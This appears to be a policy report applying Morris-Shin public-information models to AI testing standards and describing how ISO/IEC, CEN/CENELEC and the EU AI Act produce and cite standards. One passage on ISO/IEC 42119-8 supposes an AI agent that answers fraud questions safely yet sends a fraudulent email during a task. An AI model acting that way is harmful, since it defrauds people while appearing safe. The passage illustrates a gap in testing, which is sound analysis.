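Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that Morris and Shin's model favours publishing information. A public signal that is at least as precise as each private one always does more good than harm, since (2r − 1)b is less than b. Svensson thought central banks easily pass this test because they spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private firm. He cited Romer and Romer's finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

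Svensson also pointed out that making a public signal slightly more precise does harm only when its precision, a, is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)b. This threshold is at most b/8, reached at r = 0.75. With r = 0.75 and b = 1, the error rises from 1.00 to 1.33 as a goes from 0 to 0.125, then falls, returning to 1.00 at a = 0.5. In this case, a standard with a precision of 0.3 is worse than none, but improving it would still help. Svensson considered the comparison with no public information hypothetical, because some always exists.

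In a reply, also in *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that when the desire to match is strong, a public signal can need high precision to be worth having. At r = 0.95, for example, it needs at least 90% of the precision of a private signal.

They also questioned the assumption that everybody's errors are independent. In their example, two parties have private estimates that share an error, as they might if both had absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom. An authority has two readings of the truth, one with the shared error and one without it. It can publish its best combination of the two or only the independent one. When the first reading contains the shared error at full strength and r is 0.5, the parties' squared error is 0.39 if the authority publishes the combination and 0.35 if it publishes only the independent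 reading, even though the combination is more accurate.

Either announcement is better than silence, which would leave the error at 0.50. The example therefore supports independence more than secrecy. Its result also depends on the numbers chosen. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the authority's reading contains half the common error, as it would if the authority averaged the private estimates. In that case, publishing the combination reduces the error to 0.20.

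James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, also defended Morris and Shin, but on different grounds. They found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on the economy directly. Presumably an authority with other tools has less need to influence people by publishing information. An AI regulator that can inspect individual systems might likewise have less need of a rough public standard.

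Svensson's argument probably holds for most businesses that buy or adapt AI systems, since a committee of specialists will usually know more about testing than they do. It is weaker for the developers of the most capable models. Their engineers work with systems that the committee may never have seen, and the standard describes what the committee knew when it finished writing. The standard could therefore mislead these developers, even if it helps a small company that uses their models.

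### When matching has value of its own

The conclusion changes if agreement among companies benefits anyone besides those companies. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) compared how strongly people want to match each other with how strongly they should want to for society's benefit. In Morris and Shin's model, people want to match with strength r, while the best strength for society is zero. Angeletos and Pavan trace the harm from public information to this gap.

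In another example, investors' projects pay more when total investment is higher. Each investor wants to match the others, but has no reason to consider how their own investment benefits the others. Society would be best off if investors matched each other twice as strongly as they do. More precise public information always helps these investors, even though it can make total investment more volatile.

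A small change to the testing example has a similar effect. Suppose differences between companies' testing periods are themselves harmful, for instance because customers can't compare the results. Society's total loss is then 0.25 times the squared error plus 0.75 times the average squared gap between two companies' choices. Without a standard, the loss is 1.75. The standard of precision 0.2, which did net harm before, now reduces the loss to 0.79 because it brings companies' choices much closer together.

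This poor standard is better than none even if only slightly more than 7% of the loss from differing is a real loss to society and the rest is a contest between companies. The share needed never exceeds 25%, whatever the values of r and the two precisions, provided that companies know how precise the standard is.

Society clearly gains when companies use the same format for incident reports. It is less clear that society gains when they all test for the same length of time. If the standard is too short, it may be better for some companies to ignore it and test for longer. An inaccurate reference is therefore more dangerous when it sets how cautious companies should be than when it sets a format or vocabulary.

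Angeletos and Pavan also describe a case in which any information, public or private, can do harm. It arises when something raises the private return on an investment by more than it benefits society. If more than half of that extra return comes at society's expense, giving investors more accurate information about it makes things worse. Even a benchmark that showed developers exactly how profitable a risky release would be might do harm in this way.

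### How much weight people actually give a shared reference

Cornand and Heinemann tested the model in Strasbourg with 288 participants, mostly students (*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, 2010). In each round, a computer paired them at random and drew a number between 50 and 450. Each participant saw a private clue and a clue that their partner also saw, both within 10 of the number and equally precise. Each then chose a number and earned more the closer it was to the drawn number, to their partner's choice, or to a mixture of the two.

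The table shows results from the twelve main sessions, using only the second half of the rounds except when r is 0. Accuracy alone would justify a weight of 0.50 on the shared clue whenever the number itself matters.

| Weight on matching (r) | Predicted weight on the shared clue | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Participants gave the shared clue more weight as matching became more important, but less weight than the model predicts. In six further sessions, which ran the tasks in a different order, they gave the shared clue a weight of 0.54 at r = 0.5. Even when participants were paid only for matching, most groups gave the private clue some weight and so failed to match perfectly.

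This is partly because people underestimate how much a shared clue reveals about what others think. In the six further sessions, participants also had to guess their partner's estimate of the number. The best guess gives their own private clue a weight of 25%, but they gave it 43%. Cornand and Heinemann calculated that this mistake was too small to explain the whole shortfall. Participants also seemed to reason only a step or two ahead. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) likewise found that people reacted in the predicted direction but less strongly than predicted, and attributed this to limited reasoning and lack of attention to public announcements.

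Limited reasoning makes an inaccurate reference less harmful. Suppose each company assumes that its rivals weigh the standard purely by its accuracy, and responds optimally to that. Cornand and Heinemann show that if everyone reasons this way, more precise public information never does harm in Morris and Shin's model. Companies would give the standard of precision 0.2 a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.44, and their error would be 0.90, compared with 1.00 without the standard.

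Caring less about matching offers almost no protection against an old standard that everyone treats as new. In the ageing example, companies that cared less about matching but ignored the standard's age would give it a weight of 0.92, and the standard would become worse than none after about 1.85 years instead of 1.75. Persuading people to notice a standard's age therefore matters more than persuading them to care less about matching.

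Companies may behave differently from the students, because company lawyers have more time to consider what rivals will do. But the students knew exactly how precise both clues were, and companies rarely know that about a standard.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the standard is right on average, so companies know that it may be wrong but have no reason to expect it to be too high or too low. A bias that companies don't suspect is more dangerous. With b = 1 and r = 0.75, a standard of precision 1 reduces the companies' error to 0.68. If it also recommended about 0.7 weeks too little on average, whether by mistake or by design, the benefit would disappear.

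Squared error also penalizes one week too much testing the same as one week too little. If the extra week only delays a product, while the missing week allows a dangerous system to be released, a standard that is too low does far more damage than one that is too high. A committee unsure of the right number would then do better to recommend more testing than its best estimate.

The model also has only one equilibrium. In the assurance game, developers could settle on either waiting or releasing, and a shared reference might move them from one to the other. Angeletos and Pavan note that when there is more than one equilibrium, the value of information may depend on which one people choose. An agreed testing period that is somewhat wrong could still be worth having if developers would hardly test at all without it.

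The model also leaves out how a standard affects the amount companies learn for themselves. Morris and Shin point out that people who rely less on private information have less reason to acquire it. A company that expects to follow the standard may cut its own research, leaving fewer engineers who could notice that the standard has become wrong.

The people who maintain an inaccurate standard may not notice the problem either. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank watches the markets to decide what to do next, but the better it has become at shaping traders' beliefs, the more the markets simply repeat its own views. A committee that surveys industry practice before revising a standard has the same problem. If most companies test for eight weeks because the standard recommends it, the survey will show that eight weeks is normal, and the committee may take this as evidence that eight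 weeks is enough.

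## How standards bodies write and approve a standard

An inaccurate standard does less harm if the committee responsible can correct it quickly, so the committee's speed and membership matter. ISO and IEC write their AI standards together. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure and, for the first time, gives both organisations the same rules. They published it in July 2026, and ISO told its committees to apply it from 5 October (ISO, 2026).

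### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. A national body can join each committee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a vote and ignores the reminder becomes an observer.

| Stage | Document | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
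|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
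| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry |
| Publication | International Standard | None | Correction of errors within 6 weeks |

Suppose a national body wants an international standard for testing CV-ranking programs for bias. It submits a proposal with at least an outline of the text and the name of a project leader, and the committee's P-members vote. At least five of those in favour must also nominate experts to do the work, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members. A no vote counts only if the member gives a reason, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good.

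A working group then writes the draft. P-members appoint most of its experts, who are supposed to speak for themselves and not for their countries. When the group agrees on a text, the committee circulates it to its members, who should raise technical objections at this point. The committee must respond to every comment. The chair may skip this circulation if the experts already agree.

At the enquiry stage, every national body can vote, whether or not it belongs to the committee. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and national bodies normally vote again on a final draft, which nobody may change except to fix obvious editorial errors. If a member points out during this vote that the bias test no longer suits current products, but the draft passes anyway, the committee keeps the comment for the next review.

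### What counts as agreement

ISO and IEC define consensus as broad agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important group affected by the standard keeps opposing a point of substance. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection comes from an important interest and has been sustained. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record it and carry on. When they aren't sure there is consensus, they may accept a two-thirds vote of the participating members (P-members).

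This gives the chair a lot of discretion. If experts from two countries think a proposed bias test is too weak, the chair can treat them as an important interest or as a couple of dissenters. The chair has no vote and must set national loyalties aside, but the national body that runs the committee's secretariat nominates the chair. A chair can serve for up to nine years.

The later votes depend less on judgement. Suppose 30 P-members vote on the enquiry draft, 21 for and 9 against. The 70% in favour meets the two-thirds rule, but if nobody else votes, the draft fails because 30% of the votes are against it and the limit is a quarter. When only P-members vote, a draft therefore needs the support of at least three-quarters of them. If eight national bodies from outside the committee also vote in favour, the opposition falls to 9 votes in 38, or 24%, and the draft passes.

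Abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments don't count. If 25 of 40 P-members abstain, 12 votes in favour and 3 against are enough to pass a draft. ISO and IEC sensibly encourage national bodies to abstain if they lack expert input, but this means a few countries may decide the content of a specialised AI test.

A national body that loses can appeal within eight weeks, and can take the appeal as far as the governing board of ISO or IEC if necessary. An appeal against a draft must raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the organisation's reputation. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

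### How long it takes

ISO and IEC cancel any project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months of joining the committee's work programme, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. Comments and voting take at least 20 weeks for one pass through the committee and enquiry stages, and the committee may take up to 36 more weeks to compile comments and prepare texts. Without an extension, that leaves about 100 weeks to write the first draft and repeat any stage that goes badly.

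The 36 months don't include the proposal vote, which normally takes 12 weeks, or the time to distribute, vote on and publish the final draft, which can be another 24 weeks. A standard that takes all the available time appears about three years and eight months after its proposal, or a year later with the extension. The committee may also have spent up to two years exploring the idea before the proposal.

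In the earlier ageing example, companies that still treated a standard as new after 1.75 years would have been better off without it. The numbers were illustrative, but if a committee fixes its main technical choices in an early draft, most of that time could pass before a standard on a fast-moving subject is published.

Commercial rivalry adds to the delay. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards and also works by consensus. The Task Force took longer to agree on standards in 2003 than in 1993, and the internet had become commercial in between. Simcoe estimated how involved companies were in each working group from the email addresses of people in its discussions. He also compared standards with the Task Force's purely informational documents, which need less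 agreement. He attributed the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would gain from them.

These committees were playing the game with rival preferences. Everybody wanted a standard, but each company had reason to hold out for the version closest to its own product. The same may happen in AI as more laws and contracts come to depend on standards. An AI safety committee can get past such a dispute by adopting vague wording that suits everyone, an option that engineers connecting two machines usually lack. That would speed up agreement, but the standard would settle fewer cases.

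A committee that can't agree on an International Standard, or doesn't want to wait for one, can publish a different kind of document.

| Document | May it set requirements? | Vote needed to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical Specification | Yes | Two-thirds of the P-members voting |
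| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | A simple majority of the P-members voting |
| Technical Report | No | A simple majority of the P-members voting |

The two kinds of specification are quicker to produce because they skip the enquiry stage and go to a single eight-week vote. But ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, as long as they don't conflict with an existing International Standard, so companies have less reason to expect everyone else to use any one of them.

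### When a committee has to look again

Under ISO's older rules, committees review each International Standard at least every five years. From 1 May 2027, ISO will replace this systematic review with a "stability date", the date until which users can expect the text to stay the same. A first edition's stability date can be up to five years away. Before that date, the committee has to consider whether the document is outdated, then confirm, change or withdraw it.

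A committee that confirms a standard can set the next stability date up to 12 years ahead, so an AI standard could go 17 years unchanged with only one review. An AI committee would have to be quite careless to let this happen, because it is supposed to choose dates that suit the maturity of the subject and may start a revision at any time. But the rules no longer require it to review the standard every five years.

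### Who takes part and who pays

Companies can't be members of ISO or IEC, so they usually take part through a mirror committee, a national group that follows the work of an international committee and prepares its country's comments and votes. For example, DIN, Germany's national body, lists a German group on data as the counterpart of the international and European working groups responsible for one data-quality standard. National bodies must take account of all relevant interests in their country, but they can choose how to do so.

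Other organisations can contribute to the work through a formal liaison, but they cannot vote. Benchmark builders have a particular interest in doing so. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that two ISO/IEC documents on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples and that it is contributing to a third.

Much of the discussion is private. Journalists cannot attend meetings, and participants cannot comment publicly on what others argued there. This privacy probably makes it easier for experts to give up a position, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who weakened a requirement.

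Dues from national bodies provide most of the funding for the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva. Hosts are not allowed to charge people to attend a meeting, but ISO and IEC don't pay the experts, so employers usually cover their time and travel. If an expert earns €100,000 a year and spends a tenth of their working time on a standard for three years, the employer pays €30,000 plus travel. That expense is minor for a large AI company but may be more than a small charity can afford.

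Standards bodies also sell the finished text. ISO and IEC hold the copyright, and national bodies may republish it as a national standard. The income helps pay for the system, and without it they would need more money from governments or from the companies that help write the drafts. But a document that people have to buy is a weaker shared reference. A rejected job applicant, for instance, can't easily check whether the employer's software meets a standard if buying the standard costs more than they would spend on one application.

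### The AI committee and its standards

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, dates from 2017. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts took part in its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The United States, China and the United Kingdom were represented.

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and chooses safeguards. It compares these safeguards with a list in an annex and has to justify leaving out any on the list. It also audits itself, and its managers review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the company. Like the European standard EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 is a process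 standard, so a certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

Several other standards support this one. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 42005 covers the assessment of a system's effects on people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors who issue the certificates. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms, and it may turn out to be the most useful of these standards because other documents can reuse its definitions. For example, ISO/IEC (2025), an overview of AI testing, uses the stages of an AI system's life from ISO/IEC 22989.

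Singapore has proposed a more specific document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on assessing the quality and safety of generative AI. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. IDM describes it as a proposed international standard, but ISO lists it as a Technical Specification, which can still set requirements but needs less agreement.

The vote on the proposal for this document closed by 10 June 2025, according to a project page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The German page, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date. In June 2026, ISO still listed the document at stage 20.00, the beginning of the preparatory stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. If the 36-month limit runs from September 2025, the draft must reach its final vote by September 2028. It can't get an extension,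 because only International Standards qualify for one.

The document's scope may become a bigger problem than its schedule. It covers systems that take a written prompt and return text, while developers increasingly sell agents that can also browse the web, run code and send messages. An agent might answer every question about fraud safely and still send a fraudulent email while carrying out a task. Testing for that would require watching what the agent does as well as reading its answers.

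### Other routes to a standard

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lets companies join directly. Its members can approve a technical specification on their own, but a full European standard also needs the votes of national standards bodies. ETSI based its AI security standard, EN 304 223, on a code of practice that the British government published in early 2025. It turned the code into a technical specification within months, then into a European standard that is free to download. Starting from a finished text saved a lot of time but gave the British government a lot of influence over the content.

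ETSI also publishes technical reports. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026) describes one that gives formulas for 18 measures of data quality, including accuracy, fairness and privacy. In a test on a well-known set of US census data, about 31% of the men but only 11% of the women had high earnings, which the report treats as a warning sign of bias. The figures may accurately record unequal pay, but they would still be a poor guide for a program that decides whom to hire, so whether the gap is a fault depends on what the data is for. SC 42 has its own standard on data-quality measures, which leaves companies to choose between two references on the same subject.

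At IEEE, the engineering association, the people who vote on a standard represent themselves or their organisations, not countries. At least 75% of the voting group must return a ballot, and 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. In a group of 100, if 75 return ballots and none abstains, 57 yes votes are enough. IEEE has used this process for standards on the transparency of autonomous systems and on algorithmic bias. A group of specialists can approve a standard without persuading dozens of national bodies, but a government that had no part in the vote may feel less obliged to use it.

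Governments have the most direct role at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Companies can join and help write its standards, which it calls recommendations. On most technical subjects, a text passes unless someone raises a substantial objection during a short comment period. If a text has implications for policy or regulation, the member states decide, and any one of them can block it at the final meeting. Approval therefore carries political weight, but rival governments are unlikely to approve anything demanding on a subject as contentious as AI safety.

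The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can issue guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, without an international vote. It revises this guidance after public comment. In 2025 it began a pilot project to publish "zero drafts", which it develops with public input and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The first subjects were the documentation of AI models and datasets, and AI testing. A good zero draft could save a working group months of writing, though national bodies would still need the same time to vote. In 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on AI agents, including how to secure them and how they should identify themselves to other systems. The initiative addresses some of what ISO/IEC 42119-8 leaves out.

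### What trade law adds

An international standard can influence national law even where no legislature has adopted it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. A regulation that follows such a standard and pursues a legitimate aim, such as safety, is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so a country that complains has to prove that it is one.

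The European Community lost a case about sardines under these rules in 2002. It let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species of fish, while an international food standard also allowed it for others, including one from Peru, if the label distinguished them. Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Community should have based its regulation on the international standard.

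A document agreed by several countries doesn't automatically count as an international standard. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body decided in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels that a standard from a regional dolphin agreement did not qualify, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. An AI safety test designed by a few allied governments probably wouldn't qualify either, for the same reason. ISO and IEC are in a stronger position because they designed their procedures to meet a WTO committee's six principles for international standards, which include openness, transparency and consensus.

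The trade rules have less force for AI than for ordinary goods. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a medical scanner that contains an AI system, but a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service. The WTO has also had no working Appellate Body since late 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. The agreement probably matters most when officials are drafting a regulation, because copying an international standard is easier than defending a departure from it.

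### The Chinese-led standard that Europe adopted

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator held a press conference about AI standards. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reported from the conference that the European Union had adopted a data-quality standard developed under Chinese leadership, which would help assess compliance with European requirements. Two days later, IT之家's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*, citing Chinese state television, described the standard as an important technical reference for AI compliance in more than 30 European countries.

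The standard is ISO/IEC 5259-4, which describes a process for ensuring the quality of training data. Europe did adopt it, but a year and a half before the press conference. The cover of CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) gives the approval date as 18 May 2025. The adoption also seems to have been routine. Lithuania's page for the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), shows that a public enquiry ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025 and drew no comments. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists European versions of parts 1 to 3 of the same series as valid from 2 June 2025, so Europe did not single out the part that China had led.

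CEN adopted the standard, not the European Union. CEN is an association of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, some of them outside the EU, and each member has to publish every European standard as a national one. That requirement probably explains the figure of more than 30 countries. The figure doesn't mean that 30 regulators examined the standard and chose to use it.

The claim of Chinese leadership is fair, but the leader of an ISO/IEC project only manages the drafting and must act in an international capacity, and the national bodies vote on the result. Other countries lead projects too. Newswise's *ETRI Establishes International Standards for AI* reports that a South Korean research institute led part 1 of the series. Still, China has led the development of 78 international AI standards by its regulator's count, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international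 standards on AI*.

A company in Europe can follow the standard now and may find it useful for organising its data, but CEN's approval alone doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

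## How a standard gains legal force under the EU AI Act

A European standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has requested it, checked it against the law and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The law sets broad "essential requirements", and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI supply the technical details. A toy maker can follow a standard instead of working out alone what the law means by a safe toy.

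Toy makers knew a good deal about safe toys before anybody wrote a standard for them. For AI, the EU requested standards on some subjects before engineers had settled on a method, and it set a date by which companies would need them. The standards were late, so the EU postponed the date.

### From the law to the Official Journal

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the maker of a CV-ranking program to look for possible biases in its training data and take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't name a test or say how large a gap between men and women is too large. Such a requirement gets its technical detail in six steps:

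1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which names the legal requirements that the standards should cover.
2. Experts in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, draft the text.
3. National standards bodies open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
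5. The Commission reviews the standard and can refuse it.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the reference in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts at this point.

The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Each standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on JTC 21. Providers can use the annex to see which duties the standard covers.

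The European Commission closely follows the drafting of the standards but doesn't write them. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addresses how much outsiders can learn about the process. The Commission maintains that it can reject a standard that doesn't match the law but can't dictate the technical content. That distinction is hard to keep when the law is vague. If officials say that a bias test is too weak to satisfy Article 10, they are also partly saying what the test should be.

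The Commission's own staff assess the AI standards. Outside consultants assessed standards for other laws, and they often found problems only after drafting had finished, which led to rejections and revisions. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts, and by the end of that year the Commission had promised to assess each requested standard before its public enquiry. One draft on cybersecurity needed so many improvements that the experts rewrote it.

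### What a provider gains

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an inspector doubts that the maker of the CV program has an adequate quality management system. If the maker follows a cited standard on the subject, the inspector has to show that the system breaks the law. Otherwise, the maker has to show that the system complies. The standard is voluntary, so a provider with a better method can use that instead, but must explain it to any authority that asks.

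The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority with enough evidence can overturn it. Following a standard also doesn't take a product out of the high-risk class, even if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards and then checks the product itself. Some manufacturers had hoped it would, but the Commission rejected this reading in draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

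Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may check its own system if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, or the provider applies only part of them, it must hire a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. The makers of hiring programs can check their own systems with or without the standards, so a missing standard affects them less.

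### The two court rulings

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice what legal weight European standards for crushed rock had. A builder had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin and sued the supplier after the floors and ceilings cracked.

The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. It pointed to the Commission's control over the process, including detailed monitoring of the standards bodies. The Court can therefore rule on what the standard means. But it also held that the presumption doesn't bind a national court deciding, under ordinary sales law, whether goods were fit for their purpose. An employer that bought a faulty CV-screening program could likewise sue the seller for breach of contract, even if the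 seller had followed every harmonised standard.

After the ruling, the Commission gave its officials guidance on checking standards. It also moved the references from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission had refused because the standards bodies held the copyright and sold the documents. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that the standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law is, so the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interest. The Court didn't decide whether anyone can hold copyright in a harmonised standard.

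Under the ruling, the rejected job applicant who can't afford to buy a standard can ask the Commission for any that it has cited. The ruling doesn't require the standards bodies to put their catalogues online. In October 2026, the Commission proposed writing the access rules into legislation and creating registers to make the texts easier to obtain, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Parliament and the national governments still have to agree.

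### Objections and common specifications

A national government or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that doesn't fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies and charities can't start this procedure, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it for them.

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if CEN and CENELEC have refused a request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or give too little attention to fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them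 must show that its own solution is at least as good. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

This power gives the Commission some leverage over a deadlocked committee, because experts who can't agree among themselves may still prefer a compromise to rules written by the Commission. The threat is less convincing because the Commission, which blamed the delays in JTC 21 largely on a shortage of technical expertise, would probably have to recruit from the same small group of experts to write its own rules.

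### How the timetable slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Commission sends its first request, before the AI Act is law |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | A new request replaces the first |
| August 2025 | The deadline for the standards passes |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree to speed up six drafts |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties |
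| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

The experts began writing the standards while the law's text was still changing, and their committee was unusually large. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes hundreds of participants from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods. In an earlier article, he attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus and a shortage of existing practice. The Commission attributes it to a lack of expertise, which is compatible with Smith's explanation but suggests a different remedy. More experts would help if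 nobody knew how to write a good test, but they might slow the work if the committee already had several tests and couldn't choose between them.

Under the original law, the duties for hiring systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited its first standard. The Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but they would begin no later than the two dates in the table. Parliament and the national governments kept the dates and dropped the link to availability. The European Union also blamed delays in setting up national authorities, so a complete set of standards would have solved only part of the problem.

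With fixed dates, unlike under the Commission's plan, companies know when to be ready and nobody can postpone the law by prolonging committee discussions. The risk is that the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

### The dispute over the October 2025 measures

*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes that the organisations' technical boards made to the procedure. First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for final comments before the public enquiry. Second, a draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the formal vote and go straight to publication, and the committee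 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Supporters argued that companies urgently needed standards to follow and that the measures left enough room for objections. The working groups could still comment, the enquiry was still open to everyone, and the boards described the measures as exceptional and temporary. The Commission backed the measures at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November.

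Several members of the committee disagreed. They warned that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS. Some drafters thought the shorter process was likely to seriously harm standardisation itself. Under the shorter process, an expert who had spent three years negotiating a definition could find that a few colleagues had rewritten it and that the working group had only one more chance to comment.

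Skipping the final vote also makes the enquiry harder for a national body that supports most of a draft but has found a flaw in it. The body can vote yes and send a comment, which leaves the flaw in the published standard, or vote no and risk sinking the draft. Under the normal procedure, it could vote yes and expect the committee to consider the correction before the final vote.

The objection about consensus is stronger for a standard on bias than it would be for, say, a log format. A bias standard influences how much care the law requires, so a small group could make it stricter or more lenient while leaving it usable for everyone else. CMS says that the accelerated drafts focus on trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

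The supporters' case also weakened when the EU postponed the duties. In October 2025, the boards were working towards a start date less than ten months away. The duties for hiring systems were delayed by 16 months, so the committee could hold a vote, correct known flaws and still finish before they begin, provided the drafts are nearly ready.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286 provides little evidence of whether the shortcut works. Its public enquiry was already about to open when the boards met, and it closed on 22 January 2026. National bodies then held a formal vote, which ended on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June, so the 12 July adoption date in Digital Policy Alert's record is probably the publication date.

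The Commission cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The decision gives providers that apply the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. Article 17 requires a quality management system, including procedures for testing, data management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents.

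The presumption is narrower than the standard's topics might suggest, and CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it wrote that the standard "changes everything". Its announcement of the approval mentions risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, all of which have their own articles in the Act. The maker of the CV program can use EN 18286 to show that it has a procedure for examining training data, but if an inspector asks whether the data meets Article 10, the maker has to answer without a presumption.

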